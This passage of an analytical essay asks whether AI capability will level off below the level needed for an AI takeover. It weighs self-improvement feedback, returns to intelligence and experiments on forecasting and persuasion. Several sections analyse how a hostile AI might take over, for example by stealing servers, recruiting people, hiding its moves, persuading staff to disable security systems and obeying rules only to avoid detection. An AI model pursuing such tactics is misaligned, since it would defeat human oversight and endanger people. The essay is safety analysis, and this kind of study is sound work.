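Patel's version of the argument takes newer training methods into account. He points to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into training material, including worked examples and practice tasks that a program can score. He believes it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at programming without human experts. He expects an AI meant to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress to need similar material from those fields, and he isn't sure how it would get any.

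Greenblatt thinks expert data has mattered less than this. He guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. He would not expect losing the last two doublings of expert data to make a huge difference, because practice tasks have improved mainly as companies have learned what to build and used AI to build it. Patel replies that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would halt without it.

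Both can be right, because Greenblatt is talking about having somewhat less data and Patel about having none. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a company divides its budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in output from using 1% more of it. Greenblatt guesses that data accounts for 5 to 9% of what companies spend on data and computing power together, so 10% more data would increase progress by less than 1%. But this result holds only for small changes, so it doesn't show how an AI would learn a skill for which no expert material exists.

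Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Patel is working with a student, Jerry Han, to train some models on the newest data with the best algorithms from each year since 2019, and others on each year's data with the newest algorithms. Greenblatt proposes comparing current training methods that use very few experts with 2024 methods that use many. He expects the current methods to do quite well.

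### Skills that AI cannot practise

Patel is most sceptical about abilities that developers cannot test in a sealed computer environment. His examples include running a successful business, negotiating a trade deal and outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. Each of these takes months or years, involves people who react, and ends without a score that a program can calculate. An AI designing its own successor might have no way to tell whether the successor was any better at them.

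Greenblatt's main reply is that an AI can learn how to learn. Developers could train it in a huge variety of artificial situations where it has limited resources, must work out what is going on and is set back by its mistakes. It would then quickly learn to work in a chip factory, even though its training had never included one. He thinks most fields are shallow enough for a talented generalist to become good at them after some study and practice. Patel doubts this, and says a clever new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do.

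Programming offers some evidence for both Patel's view and Greenblatt's. According to Greenblatt, a current model can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar program in an hour as a person learns in perhaps a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, well below that of someone who has worked on the program for two years. Patel predicts this kind of stall. But Greenblatt says models from 2024 and early 2025 levelled off after the equivalent of about a day of human learning, so the stall comes later with each generation. He also believes AI has improved substantially in almost every field where success is hard to check, though it often remains worse than professionals.

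Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Ajeya Cotra have a similar disagreement in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan says AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while doing real work inside organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asks whether AI might instead transfer what it learns from fields where data is easy to collect. If Narayanan is right, AI would keep getting better at politics and management as organisations used it, but no faster than those organisations gained experience.

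A limit on these skills might not keep AI below the takeover level. Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world if it were extremely good at AI research and at designing chips, robots and factories, even if it remained poor at politics. Patel compares this to visitors arriving in the 18th century with steamships and Maxim guns, who would hardly need to understand Parliament. The comparison is useful but leaves out that an AI that designed everything would still need people to let it build. As long as they could refuse, it would need some of the skills it lacked.

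### What the mathematics results show

Human examples limit a model much less when a computer can check its answers. Reinforcement learning can then reward successful attempts even if no person knows the solution, so the model can surpass the best human, as Go programs did.

AI has produced new results in mathematics, including counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians had taken seriously. This is strong evidence against a general ceiling at human level, and the clearest outside games. Patel, who has long doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, describes the progress of 2026 as a major reason to think that AI can advance very quickly wherever it can check its own work.

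It is less clear how far the evidence applies beyond mathematics. Patel notes that the successes are mostly specific results that someone can verify, and that AI has not invented anything comparable to group theory or topology. He also wonders whether some results came from combining fields that no single mathematician knew well enough. If so, part of the progress could be a one-time gain, and progress could slow once AI had found the easier combinations.

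Greenblatt sees no sharp line between proving a conjecture and founding a field. AI already finds new constructions and new ways to think about a problem, and he expects it to move gradually from these to larger theories. He also considers AI research easier to learn than mathematics in two respects: it depends less on deep abstractions, and partial success is visible. A researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, but a mathematician often can't tell how close an incomplete proof is to being finished.

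A fair test of generalisation would be to measure how much a model that had greatly improved at mathematics had also improved at something its developers had not trained it for and could judge only later, such as managing a business for a year. If it improved at similar rates in both, the shortage of expert data would matter little. If it improved greatly at mathematics but barely at management, the limit Patel describes would be real for at least some abilities. The mathematics results alone cannot show which is true, because they come from the field where training works best.

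### Whether research becomes harder faster than AI improves

Even with plenty of data, the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for research that makes it 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs over 16 years to recover its money and cannot fund faster and faster research from the savings.

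AI research might escape this pattern because AI can do the research itself. Economists describe the outcome with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

If r is 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, and twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months, the next four take:

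| r | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

If r stayed at 2, an infinite number of doublings would happen in just over 20 months, which is impossible. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who studied this feedback in a 2025 report for Forethought, accept that r must fall as software approaches its limits. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through them. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, but see no good reason for this to happen just above the level at which AI can replace human researchers.

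Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson agree with earlier work that past software progress would not have sustained itself with a fixed number of human researchers, so whether it can sustain itself depends on how much AI adds to the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial probability that r exceeds 1. But Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models behind the estimates misspecified, and they want targeted experiments.

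Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more simply, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. They also list other estimates of growth in software efficiency, from 2.5-fold a year for the early stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, these would put r between 0.8 and 2.1, so the evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a fade.

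The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it relies on assumptions about growth that its supporters have not justified, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome the reasons for doubt. Current estimates of r support him to the extent that nobody can show r will stay above 1 through many doublings. But they also don't show that r will fall soon, so they don't justify confidence that a ceiling is near.

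The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the blog *Morning Coffee*, makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation and its tools, not in individual brains. No single person can build an AI smarter than themselves, and he thinks no future AI could either. *Morning Coffee* replies that a modern model can run as thousands or millions of agents, which together might form the sort of society Chollet has in mind. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Chollet gives a good reason to doubt that one isolated AI could improve itself without limit, but an AI company with a million copies of its model, a stock of chips and all published research is much more like a civilisation than a person.

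### Bottlenecks in automated research

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. If every new idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of AI researchers mostly lengthens the queue for chips. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results are inconclusive.

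Greenblatt expects the worst delays in experiments so large that a company can run only a few. AI gets little practice at deciding which of these to run, and each mistake is expensive. A company can reduce the problem by using smaller models, but this sacrifices some performance. Patel mentions rumours that subtle bugs have ruined some very large training runs. Greenblatt replies that finding bugs is one of the easier skills to train, because developers can insert a bug and check whether the AI notices it.

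AI may also speed up only the parts of research it is good at. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to the cheaper process won't help much until someone improves the other. Some methods are also near a natural maximum. If software already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to produce spurts of rapid progress that then slow down.

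A temporary speed-up could still be very large. Greenblatt's median expectation is that AI able to match the best human AI researchers would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. He estimates that five years of progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvement, because a company could not expand its computing power as quickly. If software efficiency normally triples each year, eight years' worth is about 13 doublings. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, so if the first took a week, all 13 would take about 45 weeks. Research would have to begin more than 30 times as fast as it is today, which is a strong assumption. If it did, even a feedback loop that fades from the start might carry AI past the takeover level before progress became slow.

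### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's current contribution is enough to sustain an acceleration. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if companies added no more people or computing power. For this to happen, the following product must exceed 1:

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained as software improves)

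They put r at 1. The last factor is 6.5, because making software 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. Each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even using it, they get a gain of only 9% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The product is then about 0.56, which means that each improvement in software leads to a further, smaller one.

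Spread over the same 16 points, the more recent staff estimate of a twelvefold gain would give almost 17% per point when compounded, or 0.155 in the formula's logarithmic units, which is just above the threshold. The model those staff were using is newer and presumably stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points, which would bring the figure back below the threshold. Staff may also have overestimated the gain. But the figure is close enough to the threshold that better measurements could change the answer.

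Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of them list reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none of the evidence overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their basic calculation also leaves out money. Better AI earns more, and companies can spend the revenue on chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this second feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Growth in the simulation can therefore become explosive even if software research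 doesn't sustain itself, but the six-year timing assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

AI progress can fail to accelerate without reaching a soft limit. If the product stays below 1, AI can continue to improve at its present rate as long as companies keep adding people, chips and data. Progress flattens only when those inputs stop growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

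### Asymptotic intelligence

Arle's term "asymptotic intelligence" describes intelligence that approaches a level without ever passing it, as a curve approaches an asymptote. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests one way this could happen, though the post offers it only as a possibility. As a mind becomes more intelligent, it has more facts to consider and subtler connections to find among them, so raising intelligence much beyond the human level might become steadily harder.

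Whether progress appears to level off depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A chess program's expected score cannot exceed 100%. If it rises from 99% to 99.9% against the same opponent, the program has gained less than one percentage point but about 400 Elo points, roughly the difference between a strong club player and a master. To show that intelligence itself approaches a limit, someone would need a scale with no built-in maximum and evidence that progress on it slows even when research and computing power keep growing.

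The position of the asymptote matters even more for a takeover. Scaling laws already contain an asymptote, since the loss can never fall below L∞. But L∞ is the loss of a perfect predictor of text, which would be far better at predicting text than any person. An asymptote just above top-expert level would be reassuring if a takeover required still more capability, but one several times further away would make no difference to whether AI could take over. The idea of an asymptote therefore describes what a soft limit might look like, but gives little reason to expect one near human level.

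### Signs of a plateau in late 2026

General AI capability was still rising in late 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was several points above the trend since 2024, and METR had found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could not use its own time horizons to confirm or refute this for the strongest models, because its tasks had become too easy for them.

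Scores on an individual benchmark can flatten even while AI keeps improving, and people sometimes mistake this for a limit on AI. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve as ability rises. It might score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8% in successive years. The annual gain falls from 38 percentage points to less than two, although ability grows steadily throughout. Mistakes in the answer key can make scores level off even earlier. If AI reached a real limit, models would stop improving on many tests while still getting plenty of questions wrong, and more computation would no longer help.

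Steady progress doesn't rule out a limit ahead, and it has come from rapidly growing inputs. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends comparing how fast AI improves with how much companies spend on research. If progress continues only because spending multiplies every year, it will slow when spending growth slows. Much of the progress so far fits this description, although software improvements now account for a large part of it.

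The indices could also miss a plateau in the abilities that worry Patel. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve its own software, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. Most benchmarks consist of questions that a program can mark, so they mainly measure skills that developers can train directly. The Epoch index might still have reached 174 even if AI's ability to lead an organisation or hold a coalition together had stopped improving a year ago.

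## Whether greater intelligence keeps bringing greater power

AI could keep getting more capable while each improvement adds less to what it can achieve in the world. For example, a model that can plan eleven steps ahead may win no more often than one that can plan ten. If returns to intelligence fall quickly enough, an AI could be far above top-expert level and still be unable to take over. This is also a soft limit, but it applies to what an AI can achieve, and its test scores could keep rising.

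### Problems that grow exponentially

Takahashi's view that added computing power brings only logarithmic benefits comes from how much harder many problems become as they get larger. Suppose an AI is planning a conflict, and each step could develop in b different ways. To look n steps ahead, it has to examine bⁿ sequences of events. With 1,000 times more computing power, it can therefore look further ahead by

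log 1,000 / log b steps.

If each step opens 10 possibilities, 1,000 times as much computing power lets an agent examine all of them three steps further ahead, and the next three steps would take another factor of 1,000. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so with the same increase, a program that examined every move would see fewer than two moves further. Takahashi concludes that an agent with slightly better predictions has no assured advantage over its rivals.

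However, his argument is too broad, because he applies it to polynomial problems as well as exponential ones, and the returns on polynomial problems are far better. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, 1,000 times more computing power can handle a problem about 32 times as large. Even for exponential problems, the gain depends heavily on b. A planner that could safely ignore all but two options at each step would gain almost ten steps instead of three. Much of the skill in planning is knowing what to ignore, so a more intelligent AI would probably have a smaller b.

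In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies to the technologist Ramez Naam that theorems about hard problems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computers have solved this exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. Naam had used protein folding as an example of a problem that would hold AI back, but AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins without an exact simulation of the physics.

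An AI can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Nobody can break good encryption by trying every key, but Gwern points out that America's National Security Agency seldom needed to. It stole keys, intercepted computers in the post, tapped the cables between data centres and collected software bugs that nobody else had noticed. An AI seeking power would have similar choices, and would need only one of them to work.

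A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. In complexity theory, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, and the same is true in practice. The objection is fair, but it matters most for takeover plans that rely on new physical technology, because nobody has shown that bribing an official or stealing a password belongs to a hard class of problems.

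Gwern's other main argument is that a small advantage can bring a large reward. A horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead wins the race, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can eventually make a fortune. Repetition also makes a small advantage more reliable. An AI with a 55% chance of winning each round has an 84% chance of winning a best-of-101 match and a 99.9% chance of winning a best-of-1,001 match.

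A small advantage is useful to an AI that competes in business or trading, where it can lose often and continue. In a coup, the AI may get only one attempt, so if it has a 55% chance of success, it can't rely on later attempts to make up for a failure. Small advantages are therefore more useful for gathering resources over several years than for openly challenging people for control.

### Chaos and prediction

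More intelligence may also help little when nobody can measure the world precisely enough to predict it. In a chaotic system, any error in the initial measurement grows exponentially, so predictions soon become worthless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, where detailed simulations of more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and season.

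AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simple case. A ball bounces between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, and every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in its position by about five. If the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is larger than the radius of a disc. Nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better starting measurement, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce. For a player who starts with ordinary instruments, measuring 1,000 times more precisely would add only about four bounces.

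Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to control a person precisely for long. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects what people do. An AI might not need such precise control. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and an AI that wrote to a million people could predict roughly how many would reply without knowing which ones. Unpredictability would be a bigger problem if the AI's plan depended on one particular general.

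*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that such arguments would apply to humans too. Chaos also limits human planning, yet humans have gained control of most of the planet. To show that AI could do no better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which would also mean that science was almost finished. According to the post, there is no reason to believe this. Heninger and Johnson don't claim it either, since they accept that AI has plenty of room to surpass humans at many tasks.

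More importantly, control often doesn't require long-range prediction. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a good planner would likewise choose plans that don't depend on things it can't predict.

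A pinball player can't predict the ball's path far ahead but can keep redirecting it with the flippers. Similarly, an AI that already runs a large company can see what happened today and adjust tomorrow, so it needs to predict only a short way ahead. An AI confined to one computer has far fewer ways to correct its mistakes. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a familiar kind of story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that no human could follow. Chaos is a good reason to dismiss that story, but a poor reason to dismiss a takeover by an AI that people have already put in charge of things.

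### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have ratings, and one side can start with fewer pieces, so we can estimate how much material a given amount of skill is worth.

Perfect play in chess is known only for endings with a few pieces left. The best engines probably play close to perfectly in ordinary positions, since most of their games against one another from the normal starting position are draws. People weren't far behind in some respects. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, notes that engines given vast time to study the opening mostly choose moves that people had played for decades.

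If one player's Elo rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Gwern applied this to ratings from 2016, when the engine Komodo was 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. The engine's expected score was 94%. For the best engine of 2024 it was 98.8%, so a further 285 rating points had added less than five percentage points. These figures are rough, since engines and people rarely play each other in rated games.

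Gwern also calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. That figure counts every point as a win, although some of Carlsen's points would come from draws. If Komodo won 88% of the games and drew the rest, it would fail to win the match only if all five games were draws, about once in 40,000 matches. So in a match on even terms, more skill would barely raise Komodo's chance of winning.

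Greater skill is worth a lot when a chess engine starts with fewer pieces. Second Thoughts claimed that a computer could not beat the human champion if it had to start without its queen, though the essay cites no games. Special versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero have since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Without a queen, they can still beat many good amateurs in fast games, but a grandmaster with enough time to think should win.

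By the usual count, a knight is worth 3 pawns, a queen 9, and the whole starting army, excluding the king, 39. The engine can give a grandmaster a knight, about 8% of its material, and still win a fast game, but giving up a queen, about 23%, is probably too much in a slow one. Against perfect play, starting without a knight would normally lose the game. The engine wins because people make mistakes, and its developers trained it to seek complicated positions where mistakes are likely. Extra skill can therefore seem to add little in an easy contest even when it would still help a lot in a harder one.

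However, we can't infer from chess how much intelligence would make up for a lack of resources in a takeover. An AI acting for itself might start with a tiny fraction of the world's money, weapons and legal authority, which is a much bigger handicap than being a queen down. Humans could also use AI systems of their own. In chess, a grandmaster with a chess program on a phone would have little trouble winning with an extra knight.

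Other differences favour the AI. A takeover would be less like chess than shogi, a Japanese form of chess in which players can use the pieces they capture. An AI could use the servers it stole and the people it recruited, so each success would reduce its handicap. It could also hide its moves and act many times while its opponents were deciding on one. The results in fast chess suggest that this speed could matter a lot.

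### What intelligence needs to be useful

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei borrows an idea from economics to discuss how much a very capable AI could achieve. A farmer with plenty of land gains a lot from an extra worker, but one with a single small field gains very little. Amodei proposes that we think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking what else a task requires and whether it is in short supply. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

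- the speed of the outside world, since cells and machines take time to do things
- missing data, which no amount of thinking can replace
- the complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones
- laws, customs and people's reluctance to change
- the laws of physics

He expects these to be serious obstacles at first and weaker ones later, as AI finds ways around them, such as designing better experiments to produce missing data. In biology, he estimates that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That would be about a tenfold speedup, even if the AI thinks far faster than that.

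Amodei was writing about the benefits of AI that does what people want, and a hostile AI would face different constraints. It would still have to wait for factories and experiments. But many of the constraints from humans are rules that a well-behaved AI would respect, such as not harming patients or breaking the law, and a hostile AI would follow these only to avoid getting caught. However, people who agree to help a medical project would resist a takeover once they recognised it.

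Some people think intelligence itself can't increase much further. The economist Noah Smith, in a 2026 essay republished by Asia Times, quotes François Chollet's comparison of becoming more intelligent to "making the ball rounder". A ball that is already nearly round can't be made much rounder. Smith suspects this may be true of some abilities. The mathematician Terence Tao is far better than most people at mathematics, but his advice on where to have lunch is probably no better than any other bright person's.

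Smith still expects AI to transform the economy, even if it isn't much cleverer than people. Owners can make as many copies as they can buy hardware for. It could also learn from sensors all over a factory and collect the small tricks that thousands of workers know but have never written down. Smith is writing about productivity, but an AI seeking power would have the same advantages. If Chollet is right, a takeover would have to rely on numbers, speed and access, as in Karnofsky's argument about AIs of roughly human ability.

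The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power more sharply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. Gwern also uses humans as an example, but argues the opposite. Humans have about 113 times as many nerve cells as cats, and each extra cell probably added less than the last, but the total was enough to let humans remake the Earth.

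Both accounts can be true, because the human brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge, but accumulating it took tens of thousands of years. The important disagreement is whether an AI would have to repeat that process. It could start by reading most of what people have written, but it would still lack their institutions, property and machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. To keep those capabilities from becoming power, they want to give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible. They think most businesses will do this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They also doubt that AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. Like any defence against takeover that relies on AI, this view depends on the AI being loyal to the people using it.

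They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different incentives. For the question of takeover, this is a large gap, because an AI in command of weapons would have power whether or not it was more intelligent than its operators.

### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trained humans already perform close to the best possible level at many real tasks, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They were especially confident about people working in teams with simple automated tools.

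Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would change that. A perfect forecaster would say 60% and average 0.24 on such questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by irreducible error.

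A tiny difference in the score can still be valuable. If someone offered even odds on that candidate, the perfect forecaster could expect to make 20 pence on every pound bet, while the guesser would see no reason to bet. An AI with only slightly better forecasts could grow rich by making thousands of such bets, at least until other traders stopped dealing with it.

AI forecasts have improved quickly. In ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models and people forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A forecaster would get the same scores by being 89% and 91% confident in every answer, respectively, and right that often. The institute projected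 from the trend that AI would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025, an AI built by the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

Those results don't refute the prediction, because AI was approaching the best human forecasters but had not passed them. AI would have to be meaningfully better than them, not just equal, to refute it, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they haven't settled how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Many ForecastBench questions also concern prices, temperatures and other regular data, where a computer has an obvious advantage, so a fair test would have to use only the geopolitical questions.

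Even superhuman forecasts might not give an AI much power over people who had the same forecasts. Gardner, in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, expects AI to make top-quality forecasts available to everyone. Governments could then use them to anticipate an AI's plans. An AI would gain a real advantage only if it kept its best forecasts to itself or could act on them faster.

### The prediction about persuasion

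The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

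The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The best could win £1,000. AI was more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
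| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can provide. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

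In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had discussed the charity received a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

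These results do not meet the terms of the prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy in a survey. A gift of up to £1 does cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. The experiment also compared AI with individuals who could not paste in prepared text, so it provides little evidence about how AI compares with teams that have tools.

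In these conversations, AI moved opinion about one and a half times as far as uncoached elite debaters did, in large part because of its speed. This counts against their reasoning, since they expected trained humans to be near the limit in persuasion and thought human slowness was irrelevant to most tasks. If human persuaders were so far from the limit when listeners had nothing to lose by changing their minds, we should be less confident that they are near it when listeners have something to lose.

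The results give limited support to the idea that a slight advantage in persuasion would be enough for a takeover. An AI would need some people to take serious risks. For example, an engineer might have to disable a security system, or an officer might have to disobey orders. These people would have time to think and could ask colleagues for advice. They might also know and trust the humans arguing against the AI, whereas everyone in the experiments was talking to a stranger. But an AI could talk to the same person every day for a year, and nobody knows whether effects that fade after one conversation would build up over hundreds.

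A fairer test of the prediction would have AI compete against a team of experienced salespeople to persuade participants to give up a substantial sum of their own money for no good reason. The most informative test for takeover would be an authorised security exercise in which AI and professional fraud testers each tried to persuade a company's staff to break its rules. If the AI succeeded much more often than the professionals, the prediction would be wrong about the kind of persuasion that matters most for takeover.

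## Forecasting when both levels are uncertain

Even a clear result from such an exercise would cover only one of the abilities needed for a takeover, so forecasters have to treat both the takeover level and the soft limit as uncertain. If they put the two levels on one scale and state how unsure they are about each, they can calculate how likely AI is to become able to take over. The takeover level also affects how much warning people would get.

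### The chance that the soft limit is above the takeover level

We can measure both levels in orders of magnitude of effective compute above top-expert level. An AI at 0 is at top-expert level, and an AI at 2 has 100 times as much effective compute. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt speculates that one order of magnitude would let a company run three times as many copies, make each one 1.25 times as fast, and raise its ability by a little over one standard deviation. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between the median member of a profession and someone better than 84% of it.

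He guesses that when AI first automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies. Each would work 50 times as fast as a person and be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. One order of magnitude later, the company would have 60,000 copies, each over 60 times as fast as a person and slightly better than the best human researcher.

For illustration only, suppose the takeover level T is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the soft limit L is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 4. Then there is a 31% chance that an AI below top-expert level could take over, and an 11% chance that progress flattens before that level.

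AI can become able to take over only if L is greater than T. The difference L − T also has a normal distribution, and its mean is 5 − 1 = 4. If the two levels are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. Therefore

P(L > T) = Φ(4 / √20) ≈ Φ(0.89) ≈ 81%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the mean of the soft limit is 2 instead of 5, the mean difference falls to 1 and the probability to Φ(1 / √20), or about 59%.

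The two levels are probably not independent. If intelligence brings little extra power, an AI needs more of it to take over, which raises T. Developers also gain less from each improvement, so progress flattens sooner, which lowers L. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the difference becomes

2² + 4² − 2 × (−0.5) × 2 × 4 = 28,

and the probability is Φ(4 / √28), or about 78%. The correlation doesn't change the mean difference, but it makes a high takeover level and a low soft limit more likely to occur together.

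| Assumptions | Mean of L − T | Standard deviation | Probability that L exceeds T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4.5 | 81% |
| Soft limit has mean 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 59% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 4 | 5.3 | 78% |
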